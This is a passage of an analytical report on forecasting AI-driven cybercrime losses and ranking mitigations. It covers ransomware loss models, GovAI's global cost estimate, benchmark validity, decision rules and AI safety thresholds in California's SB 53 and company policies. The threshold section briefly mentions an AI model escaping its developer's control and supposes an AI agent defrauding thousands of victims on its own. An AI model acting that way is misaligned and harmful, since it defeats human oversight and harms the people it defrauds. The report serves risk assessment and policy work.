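Each percentage is the chance of completing that step after completing the one before. Multiplying the nine most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, so ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times. At roughly $0.8 million per success, the expected annual loss is about $102 million. The average ransom is low because the team assumes that only 30% of victims pay, at about $550,000 each.

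Many of these inputs rest on further guesses. To estimate that there are ten gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of the gangs left both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both break in through software flaws.

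The estimate of 200 attempts per gang is a compromise between three figures. One of them, 350, comes from records suggesting that each criminal succeeds three or four times a year. But some of those records count "affiliates", and an affiliate can be a whole gang. If the records count gangs rather than individuals, the same calculation gives 35 attempts per gang, less than half the low value in the table.

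Murray and colleagues check the model by scaling up the gangs' ransom income to the whole industry. They get about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid worldwide in 2024. However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the modeled loss. The other four-fifths is the cost of recovery, based on a survey by the security company Sophos. The survey asked companies about their most significant attack, so the average attack may well cost less.

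Multiplying all the low values gives an expected loss of about $29,000, and multiplying all the high values gives about $16 billion. Neither is a sensible forecast, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The simulation allows for this, and the next table gives its results when the AI-simulated experts estimated the effect of AI, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

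| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

AI has improved a lot since late 2025, so the right-hand column may now be the better guide.

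The $103 million and the $102 million above are different statistics, so their closeness doesn't mean that the AI of late 2025 made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely value of each input, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely inputs for late-2025 AI gives about $258 million, 2.5 times the figure without AI.

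Expected loss is the mean of the simulated distribution, not its peak. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its range implies a mean of around $450 million. An analyst adding up several scenarios needs the means, because adding the peaks of skewed distributions doesn't give a useful total.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs and the cost of an attack. Nobody has the data to tell which group was closer to the truth.

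Across the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven. It fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall has a duller cause. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

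With a minimum of 1 gang, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert considers the effect of AI and answers 5, 10 and 15, the mean drops to 10. The expected loss would fall by 26% even though the most likely value had not changed. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often did give narrower, more symmetric ranges in these scenarios.

### The GovAI estimate for all cybercrime

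Murray and colleagues model nine narrow scenarios, which don't cover all cybercrime, and they acknowledge that their models can't show how a new AI system would change the total. GovAI, a research organisation, instead starts with the current total cost of cybercrime and multiplies it by the percentage that AI adds to get the expected increase.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of the global cost of cybercrime and adds a new one. The new estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

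| Part of the total | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losses by individuals | $200 billion | A survey of about 10,000 US adults in 2020 |
| Business losses and response costs | $200 billion | A UK government survey of 2,180 businesses |
| Other spending on defense | $100 billion | Market research on cybersecurity sales |

The business figure shows how much judgment goes into the total. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That is about $726 per business, averaged over all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst one, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up.

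The factor of 3 is an openly acknowledged guess. If only the worst incident cost anything, the business figure would be about $60 billion. Businesses with a breach reported roughly 20 attacks a year on average, and if every attack cost as much as the worst one, the figure would be nearly $1.2 trillion.

The defense figure also depends on an assumption. Published estimates of cybersecurity sales in 2024 range from $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take about $200 billion and halve it, because some of the money pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business figure already includes.

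The method is crude, but it at least includes how often attacks happen. By contrast, Lukosiute and colleagues describe a RAND model that produced an estimate of $10.1 trillion by calculating the loss if attackers succeeded against every asset, which the RAND report notes would include a cornfield.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, a loss that some AI companies treat as severe enough to require stronger safeguards. A 2% rise would add $10 billion. A 20% rise would add $20 billion if the cost of cybercrime is at the low end of its 90% interval, and $200 billion if it is at the high end.

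Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect an increase of this size directly, mainly because the yearly figures also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 26% from 2024 to 2025, so a 20% rise caused by AI could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary year's growth.

Changes in reporting don't affect surveys, but surveys contain too few victims to measure losses precisely. Only about 150 businesses in the UK survey would have suffered a harmful outcome. If the standard deviation of their costs were five times the average, the standard error would be about 41% of that average, twice the size of the change to be detected.

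The total also includes defense spending, so it can stay the same while theft falls. If companies respond to AI by spending an extra $50 billion on security, and this prevents $50 billion of theft, the total stays at $500 billion. Anyone tracking the effect of AI should therefore report the three parts separately. GovAI's summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, suggests watching other signs too, such as AI-written code in malicious software, what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and changes in hiring by fraud operations.

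### Whether benchmarks predict attacks

The link between a benchmark score and a real attack is probably the weakest part of the six-step method. The ransomware model uses Cybench as the indicator for how well a gang negotiates a ransom, because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles and better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. Murray and colleagues admit that neither of the two benchmarks suits this factor. The experts also found it hard to say whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any good at extortion.

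The team also had to convert each AI's results into a single difficulty level. On BountyBench, the best system it knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, it treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

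Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, but insufficient for estimating how likely or harmful its use would be. These critics include Murray, the method's main developer, who co-wrote the paper.

Better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) converts a benchmark failure rate into an illustrative legal liability, using about 3 million queries a year and a loss per case of about $300 to $3 million. Even if the failure rate were exact, that range would make the liability estimate uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The paper rejects any universal conversion from benchmark scores to harm.

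Murray and colleagues reply that no better method exists for forecasting. Controlled trials measure uplift more directly, but they can only test systems that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic trial of a state attacking a weapons manufacturer. The team is now adding other evidence to its models, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

### Attackers and defenders who react

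A calculation that changes one factor and holds the others fixed can be badly wrong if attackers respond to profit. Suppose each attempt in the invented example costs the attackers $90 and they keep everything they steal. An attempt with a 0.5% chance of success brings in $100 on average, for a profit of $10. If AI raises the chance to 0.6%, the average rises to $120 and the profit triples to $30.

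If attempts stay at 200 per attacker, the expected loss rises from $20 million to $24 million. But attackers whose profit has tripled might well double their attempts, which would raise the loss to $48 million. Defenders would then react, and if they cut the chance of success to 0.4%, the loss would fall to $32 million and an attempt would bring in only $80 on average. Attackers would then lose $10 per attempt, so many would presumably stop.

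The experts in the ransomware study raised some of these issues. A few doubted that gangs would attack much more often, because that would attract the police. Others pointed out that joining a ransomware operation takes more than technical skill, since one major group demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new members. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* treats attackers' willingness as a separate factor from their capability, so the modeler has to consider such questions.

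Murray and colleagues leave out improvements in defense on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for small companies and local utilities for a year or two. It is less plausible for large banks, and weaker for longer forecasts.

In an online discussion of the method, one critic proposed skipping the steps. Modelers could instead describe a new AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. The critic argued that good experts would allow for profit, adaptation and government intervention without a formula for each.

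The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and cited some older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. It also argued that separate factors show where the harm comes from, which a single number can't. The critic objected that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model, and using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement. The team answered that experts asked about the total may be imagining different attacks, but it conceded that assuming fixed behavior is probably the biggest weakness of its models for now.

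Both approaches have merit, and they work well together. If multiplying the steps gives $36 million and experts asked directly estimate $80 million, the analyst can ask the experts what explains the gap. They might say that attackers would make more attempts than the model assumes, in which case the model needs changing. The team says it would like to try this once it has the time and money.

### Factors that move together

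A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the inputs are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified.

Suppose a new AI is equally likely to be a weak or a strong aid to the 1,000 attackers. A weak aid leaves them at 200 attempts each with a success rate of 0.5%, while a strong one raises this to 400 attempts each with a success rate of 0.9%.

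| | Attempts and success treated as independent | Attempts and success rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $42 million | $46 million |
| Chance of a $72 million loss | 25% | 50% |

The correlation raises the expected loss by only 10%, but it doubles the chance of the worst outcome. The correlation therefore matters more to an analyst who cares mainly about very bad years than to one who only needs the average.

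Murray and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They ask experts about each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they use a single expert's answers in each run of the simulation, so an expert's general pessimism affects the whole run. They still treat the factors within one expert's answers as independent. They say that modeling the remaining correlations would mean asking the experts for even more numbers, which could do more harm than good if estimated badly.

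### False precision

One table in the report on the nine models gives the most likely ransomware loss to a hundredth of a cent ($103,297,672.4354), but the range around it spans a factor of 200. Even that range may be too narrow, because experts are poor at judging rare, enormous losses. The team says it should model these losses separately.

The experts' answers also varied in quality. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

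Murray and colleagues defend publishing specific numbers because critics can then say which ones they think are wrong. For instance, the dispute over whether an affiliate is a person or a gang could not have arisen if the report had only called the risk "significant". But they also advise against using the exact results to make decisions yet, and they think comparisons within the models are more trustworthy than the totals.

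Sometimes it is right not to publish a figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same six steps to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It calibrates the cyberattack model with public incident data, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure.

### Finding the input that matters most

An analyst might want to know which factor accounts for the increase in losses, or which causes most of the uncertainty, and these can be different factors.

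In the invented example, AI raised attempts by 50% and the chance of success by 20%. The extra attempts alone would have added $10 million and the better success rate $4 million, but together they added $16 million. To divide up the total, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out a joint result. When the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase:

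share due to attempts = ln(1.5) / ln(1.8) = 69%

The success rate accounts for the remaining 31%. The main driver differed across the nine cyber models, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

These shares do not measure how much a safeguard would save. Undoing AI's effect on attempts would cut the loss from $36 million to $24 million, and undoing its effect on success would cut it to $30 million. These savings add up to $18 million, more than AI added to the loss, because each safeguard saves more when the other is missing.

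To find the main source of uncertainty, the analyst can vary each input in turn from its low to its high value while holding the others at their most likely values. This is the result for the ransomware model without AI.

| Input | Loss at low value | Loss at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | $10 million | $410 million |
| Attempts per gang | $38 million | $256 million |
| Recovery cost | $58 million | $209 million |
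| Running malicious code | $41 million | $184 million |
| Getting in | $43 million | $154 million |
| Average ransom | $88 million | $132 million |

Which inputs matter most depends on how the analyst groups them. When inputs are considered individually, the number of gangs matters most by far, better data on ransoms would hardly help, and each of the nine steps looks unimportant. Yet in the simulation with late-2025 AI, the overall chance of success ranged from 0.4% to 15%, a wider range in relative terms than for the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

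Which input to research first depends on the decision being made, not only on how uncertain each input is. If there are 20 gangs instead of 10, every loss in the scenario doubles, but a company deciding which step of the attack to block would make the same choice. Research on the number of gangs is more useful to an insurer, who has to set a price.

### Checking a forecast against later losses

The team has not yet tested its models against real losses. For such tests, its method paper recommends reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly figures show no effect.

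An analyst should record the expected number of attacks and the average loss in advance, along with the data source for checking each, because the total can be right when both are wrong. Suppose an analyst forecasts $36 million in losses because AI will produce 1,800 thefts of $20,000. Losses do reach $36 million, but they come from 1,000 thefts of $36,000. The total is correct, but the analyst misjudged how AI changed both the number of thefts and their size. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, the analyst should compare the official statistics with $3.6 million.

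When a predicted increase does not appear, other records can help explain why. If a bank has logged many more blocked payments, it has probably improved its defenses, and the forecast may have been right about the attackers. If attempts have not risen, criminals may not be using the AI, or may not be able to get past its safeguards.

Analysts can also test a model on past events, for example by giving it data from 2022 and comparing its forecast with actual losses in 2024. Jackson and colleagues warn that damage estimates often vary too much between sources for this to work well. Murray and colleagues found this problem with ransoms, where estimates of the average payment in 2024 and early 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million.

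Uplift is harder to check than the total, and it will get harder as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, because few attacks without AI will be left for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through trials with recruited participants.

The analyst should check the ranges as well as the central estimates. If all nine models had accurate 90% intervals and their errors were independent, four or more outcomes would fall outside the intervals less than 1% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because one surprising advance in AI could affect several kinds of attack. The published ranges also describe uncertainty about the average year, and an actual year can be unusually good or bad, so the analyst should widen them before comparing them with actual outcomes.

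A range as wide as $9 million to $1.75 billion can pass this test without being useful, because it covers almost any plausible outcome. A forecast should therefore also have to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that losses will grow next year at the same rate as last year. If it can't, the benchmark scores and expert estimates have not yet improved the prediction of losses.

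## Choosing which mitigations come first

A forecast of losses shows how large a threat is. Someone with a budget also needs to know how much of the harm a mitigation would remove and what it would cost:

harm averted per dollar = size of the threat × share prevented / cost of the mitigation

Based on the FBI's 2025 totals, halving phishing would prevent about 95,800 complaints, but cutting investment fraud by only 2% would prevent more financial loss. The costs in this table are invented.

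| | Halve phishing | Cut investment fraud by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints prevented | 95,800 | 1,460 |
| Losses prevented | $108 million | $173 million |
| Cost | $20 million | $50 million |
| Losses prevented per dollar | $5.40 | $3.46 |

At these costs, the phishing programme is better value on both measures. It remains better value on losses as long as the investment-fraud programme costs at least 1.6 times as much.

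The $108 million also excludes thefts that begin with phishing but are recorded as business email compromise. If the phishing programme also prevented 2.1% of business email compromise losses, it would save as much money as the investment-fraud programme, before accounting for the cost of either programme.

Each additional dollar spent on a mitigation can prevent less loss than the one before. Suppose a second $20 million spent on preventing phishing would prevent only another $30 million in losses, or $1.50 per dollar. The best plan is then to fund the first phishing programme, then investment fraud prevention, and then more phishing prevention if any money remains.

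This differs from some standard advice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Dividing money this way using the FBI's loss figures would give investment fraud 40 times as much as phishing, even if nobody knew how to spend most of it usefully.

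### Four decision rules

Harm averted per dollar still leaves open which harm to count. Four rules are common, and each has a serious argument behind it.

A manager who aims for the fewest incidents can find out within months whether a mitigation works, because counts vary less from year to year than losses do. Every incident also takes up somebody's time at a bank or police station, however little money the victim lost. And minimizing incidents gives a person who loses $100 the same claim to protection as a company that loses $100,000.

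If an organisation with a limited budget makes hundreds of decisions about mitigations and estimates the losses correctly, it will lose less in total by minimising expected loss than by following any other rule. The rule also allows comparisons between threats as different as ransomware and fake shops.

Some people reject adding up losses this way because no number of small annoyances seems to them as bad as one person losing their home. They would minimise the number of people seriously harmed. This rule requires a definition of serious harm but not a price for distress or injury.

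The last rule is to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. Societies recover from ordinary crime and learn from it, but they may not recover from a large enough disaster, so they can't rely on trial and error to improve their defences against one. The rule's weakness is that anyone who followed it strictly would spend any amount on a tiny reduction in the chance of disaster before spending anything on fraud.

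### Three mitigations under each rule

Three hypothetical mitigations for the made-up year cost $1 million each. An advert filter stops 8,000 of the 10,000 fake-shop scams. A payment delay stops 30 of the 50 cloned-voice thefts. Access checks make customers prove who they are before an AI model helps them with advanced hacking. The checks stop ten ordinary break-ins costing $50,000 each, and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on the power grid from 5 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

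Serious harm here means an injury, a lost job, or being unable to pay for food or rent. Assume that 1% of the fake-shop victims are poor enough that losing $100 would seriously harm them, that one in three cloned-voice thefts causes somebody to lose their job, and that the grid attack would seriously harm 100,000 people.

| What the rule measures | Advert filter | Payment delay | Access checks | Order |
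|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented | 8,000 | 30 | 10 | Filter, delay, checks |
| Expected loss prevented | $0.8 million | $3 million | $2.5 million | Delay, checks, filter |
| Expected number of people spared serious harm | 80 | 10 | 20 | Filter, checks, delay |
| Cut in yearly chance of catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 2 in 10,000 | Checks, then a tie |

Each rule ranks the mitigations in a different order, and modest changes in the assumptions change those rankings. If one gang ran all the fake shops and the analyst counted campaigns, the filter would prevent at most one incident and rank last. If only 0.1% of fake-shop victims were that poor, the filter would spare eight people serious harm and rank last on that measure too.

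The order by expected loss depends on how much the access checks reduce the chance of a grid attack, which nobody can measure. The checks rank above the payment delay if that reduction is more than 2.5 in 10,000, rather than the assumed 2. They also rank above it if the delay holds up 200,000 honest payments and each one costs the customer $5 in inconvenience. That would double the cost of the delay to $2 million, so it would prevent only $1.50 of losses per dollar of cost.

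The catastrophe rule has a different weakness. If the people who might attack the grid could get the same help from another model, the access checks would achieve nothing, and the rule would give no basis for choosing among the three mitigations.

The four rules differ less when the budget covers two mitigations. With $2 million, all of them except the count would select the access checks, because these rank second by expected loss and by serious harm.

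### Thresholds in California law and company frameworks

Laws and company policies often use thresholds, which require action once a risk or an AI model's ability reaches a certain level. The main AI thresholds resemble the catastrophe rule.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.

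The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The crimes include "theft by false pretense", so the definition can cover fraud.

In practice the law leaves out nearly all of today's fraud, because people direct the scams and no single case comes near $1 billion. At the average reported loss for investment fraud, an incident would need about 8,400 victims to reach that amount. An AI agent that defrauded that many people on its own might qualify, but only if a court treated them all as victims of one "incident", which the law doesn't define.

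An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and theft with "limited human intervention", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A months-long fraud campaign could have fitted that wording. The final text, which appears in a later analysis by the same committee, drops schemes and courses of conduct but lowers the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50.

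SB 53 leaves each company to define its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The table summarises four of them. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from 2025 policies that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces, and Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company and risk | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("High") | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful software flaws | No baseline given |
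| OpenAI, biological and chemical ("High") | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel biological and chemical weapons | Replacing the scarce experts needed for weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 | For example, the best models of 2023 |

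None of these thresholds includes a number of dollars, victims or incidents. The baselines also differ, so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions about how much help it adds.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. Its catastrophic risk policy has no threshold for fraud, and refers readers to the company's usage policy and other research for less extreme harms. It is reasonable to cover these harms separately, but someone who read only the catastrophic risk policy would learn almost nothing about how the company ranks the kinds of misuse that already happen every day.

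### One large event or many small ones

A model that contributed to one death a week would be involved in 52 deaths in a year. That is more than SB 53's threshold of 50, but no single incident would come close to it.

There are good reasons to treat a single large event differently from many small ones. Fifty casualties in one afternoon can overwhelm a hospital that could easily treat one a week. Investigators can also trace one event to one model more easily than they can trace thousands of small crimes. Ordinary criminal and consumer law already applies to the small ones.

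A cumulative limit would have to specify a period and a baseline as well as an amount. If a law limited losses from fraud involving any one model to $1 billion a year, a very popular chatbot might exceed the limit just because criminals use the same tools as everyone else. Counting only uplift, the losses that would not have occurred without the model, would avoid this, but the limit would then depend on an estimate.

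The argument for a cumulative limit is that a million people who lose $1,000 each have lost as much as one company that loses $1 billion, and many of them will find it harder to recover. A limit on single events can also be avoided by dividing the harm into smaller events. Criminals who steal $900 million in each of two attacks stay under it, and a developer has a motive to describe one long campaign as several incidents.

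The choice between a single-event rule and a total-loss rule matters less when losses have a heavy tail. If the tail index is 0.7, as in some data on breaches, the largest event typically makes up about 30% of the total. A year with $3.3 billion in losses would then usually include one event of around $1 billion, so both rules would apply. Consumer fraud can total many billions of dollars without any large event, so a single-event rule could miss it every year.

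### A common threshold based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes minimum thresholds for every company. For cyberattacks, it converts companies' differently worded thresholds into one unit, the expected harm that AI adds in a year. It divides GovAI's $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack, then estimates how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add to each if anyone could use it. The estimates vary by kind of attack.

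| Attack | Attempts per year | Success rate without AI | Loss per success | Loss without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 billion | $2.4 million |
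| All ten kinds | | | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Low-skill attacks make up 73% of the added harm. National-scale attacks, which a rule that prioritizes catastrophes would put first, add almost nothing. The paper assumes that AI would draw less skilled people into attempting national-scale attacks and that most would fail.

The estimate also depends on who can use the model. Releasing it for anyone to download and modify would double the added harm to about $136 billion, while limiting it to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.3 billion. To bring a public model down to the $1 billion a year that the paper uses for comparison, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the added harm. The $1 billion comes from SB 53, though the paper acknowledges that the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

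These dollar figures are rough guesses. The paper's values for each kind of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and its figures for how well vetting works have no source. Its loss per successful phishing attack is about nine times the FBI's average per phishing complaint, although the paper's category also includes account takeover. Using the FBI's average would reduce the estimated losses that AI adds through phishing from $19 billion to about $2 billion.

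The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attacks that AI makes possible, which lowers the total. If existing attackers improved as much, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The conclusion that the added harm from a public release exceeds $1 billion still holds after both corrections, because it mainly requires AI to increase the number of attacks by more than a fraction of 1%.

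The paper's proposed trigger has little to do with this calculation. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten tries, but the paper estimates that a model that never succeeded would still add $49.9 billion a year, nearly three-quarters as much. The paper defends the trigger separately, arguing that the first complete attack marks a real change in ability.

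The trigger also has a statistical flaw, because one lucky run can set it off. To prevent this, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval it uses, a single success is always enough. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten tries and a 92% chance in 50. Fixing the number of tries in advance, as the paper recommends, makes companies comparable, but luck still affects the result.

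### Why biological risk has no number

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same formula but measures harm in casualties. It sets no quantitative threshold because there are no observations for any of the three factors. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each factor, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

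Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. The paper found no evaluation that covers every stage of an attack, is accepted by several companies, and is still difficult for current models. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest. They measured improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, both below a preset warning level of 2. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so either model's true effect could have been above or below that level.

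The paper proposes that a future threshold apply when simulations based on expert estimates show a large enough rise in the chance of a successful attack, and when that rise comes from the stages where attackers now get stuck, which mostly involve physical work and practical skill. The chances of the stages multiply, so doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that better information alone would leave the overall chance unchanged. A better reason to concentrate on the difficult stages is that they have more room to improve. Perfecting a stage that already succeeds 90% of the time would raise the overall chance by only about 11%.

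Refusing to publish a number for biological risk is honest, but an analyst who adds up expected losses in a spreadsheet will treat the empty cell as zero, and biological risk will drop to the bottom of the list. The table should therefore mark it "not estimated", and how much to spend on it should be decided separately.

### What 272 experts thought

When records are missing, analysts can ask experts. Saeri and colleagues did this in late 2025 with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants each rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24 AI risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective mitigations.

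Under business as usual, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, this fell to 12%. For competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or states, the chance fell from 17% to 7%. The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks as the larger threat, but they expected mitigations to reduce the risk from competition slightly more, by 10 percentage points rather than 9.

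The order of the top five risks means very little, because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The rankings also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts named their three main concerns, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

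The study's scale also doesn't distinguish single events from accumulated harm, since the $100 billion need not come from one event. If AI raised the cost of cybercrime by 20% from GovAI's baseline, the increase would reach $100 billion in a year, even if it consisted entirely of small thefts. Some experts may have had accumulated losses in mind while others imagined one enormous attack.

Saeri and colleagues state that they didn't ask which mitigations work or what they cost, and that different experts may have imagined different policies. Their results can help decide which threats to seek mitigations for, but not which mitigations to fund, because a 9-point reduction might cost $10 million or $10 billion.

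### Displacement, neglect and gaming

Even a careful ranking can go wrong once people act on it. The direction of the error is often predictable.

Displacement makes a mitigation look better than it is. When a bank blocks a theft, the gang may rob another bank's customers. If d is the share of blocked attacks that move elsewhere, and r is the harm from a displaced attack relative to the original, then

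net harm averted = harm blocked × (1 − d × r)

The payment delay blocks $3 million of thefts. If 40% of those thefts move to smaller companies that lose half as much, the delay still reduces losses by $2.4 million. But if each of those thefts harms the smaller company more than 2.5 times as much as it would have harmed the original target, the delay does more harm than good.

Criminals can also move to another model, so a developer's own records would show misuse falling even if every banned customer had switched to a competitor. Anthropic writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. SB 53 partly limits the use of other models as an excuse, because its exemption for information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't apply when the other source is an AI model of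 the same general kind.

Measuring harm in dollars undervalues mitigations that protect poor victims. The advert filter ranks last by expected loss, although it spares the most people serious harm. Weighting losses relative to each victim's wealth would correct some of this. A bank could also check whom its rules leave out, since a delay that applies only to payments above $10,000 doesn't protect someone whose life savings are $3,000.

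Reclassifying complaints makes progress look greater than it is. An agency told to cut phishing complaints by 20% could meet that target by filing about 38,300 of them under other types of crime. The safest check is to total all the categories that could plausibly cover the same complaint, because moving complaints between them doesn't change the total.

Thresholds without numbers raise a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if the wording was taken at face value. It revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording may well be better, but an outsider who sees that a model hasn't crossed the threshold needs to know whether it would have crossed the old one. Companies should therefore apply both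 versions to at least one model whenever they make such a change.

The presence or absence of one extreme case can distort a budget based on last year's losses. In the made-up year, one more cloned-voice theft, of $20 million, would raise such thefts' share of losses from 83% to 96%, and a manager who allocates money by losses would cut most of the fake-shop budget. After a bad year, this method overstates the benefit of preventing large thefts, and after a quiet year it understates it. Quiet years are more common, so managers who use it usually spend too little on preventing large thefts. Averaging losses over several years helps, as does setting aside a fixed part of the budget for rare disasters.

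### A reporting template

The entries below are for the payment delay, and some details are invented. An analyst should complete one form per mitigation and use the same units throughout.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Mitigation and threat | One-day delay on large first-time payments; cloned-voice theft from companies |
| Unit, period and source | Completed thefts in a calendar year, from bank records |
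| Whose losses | Companies and banks combined, after recoveries |
| Expected without the mitigation | 50 thefts, $5 million |
| Incidents prevented | 30 blocked, 12 of them displaced, so 18 net |
| Losses prevented | $3 million blocked, $2.4 million after displacement |
| Effect of the largest case | An extra $20 million theft would raise the losses without the mitigation to $25 million |
| People spared serious harm | 10 before displacement, counting lost jobs |
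| Change in chance of catastrophe | None expected (write "not estimated" if nobody has looked) |
| Yearly cost | $1 million for banks, $1 million in inconvenience to honest customers |
| Net losses prevented per dollar | $1.20 |
| Assumption that would change the ranking | Moves above the access checks if those cut the chance of a grid attack by less than 0.7 in 10,000 |
| Date and data for checking | January 2028, using thefts and blocked payments at all participating banks |
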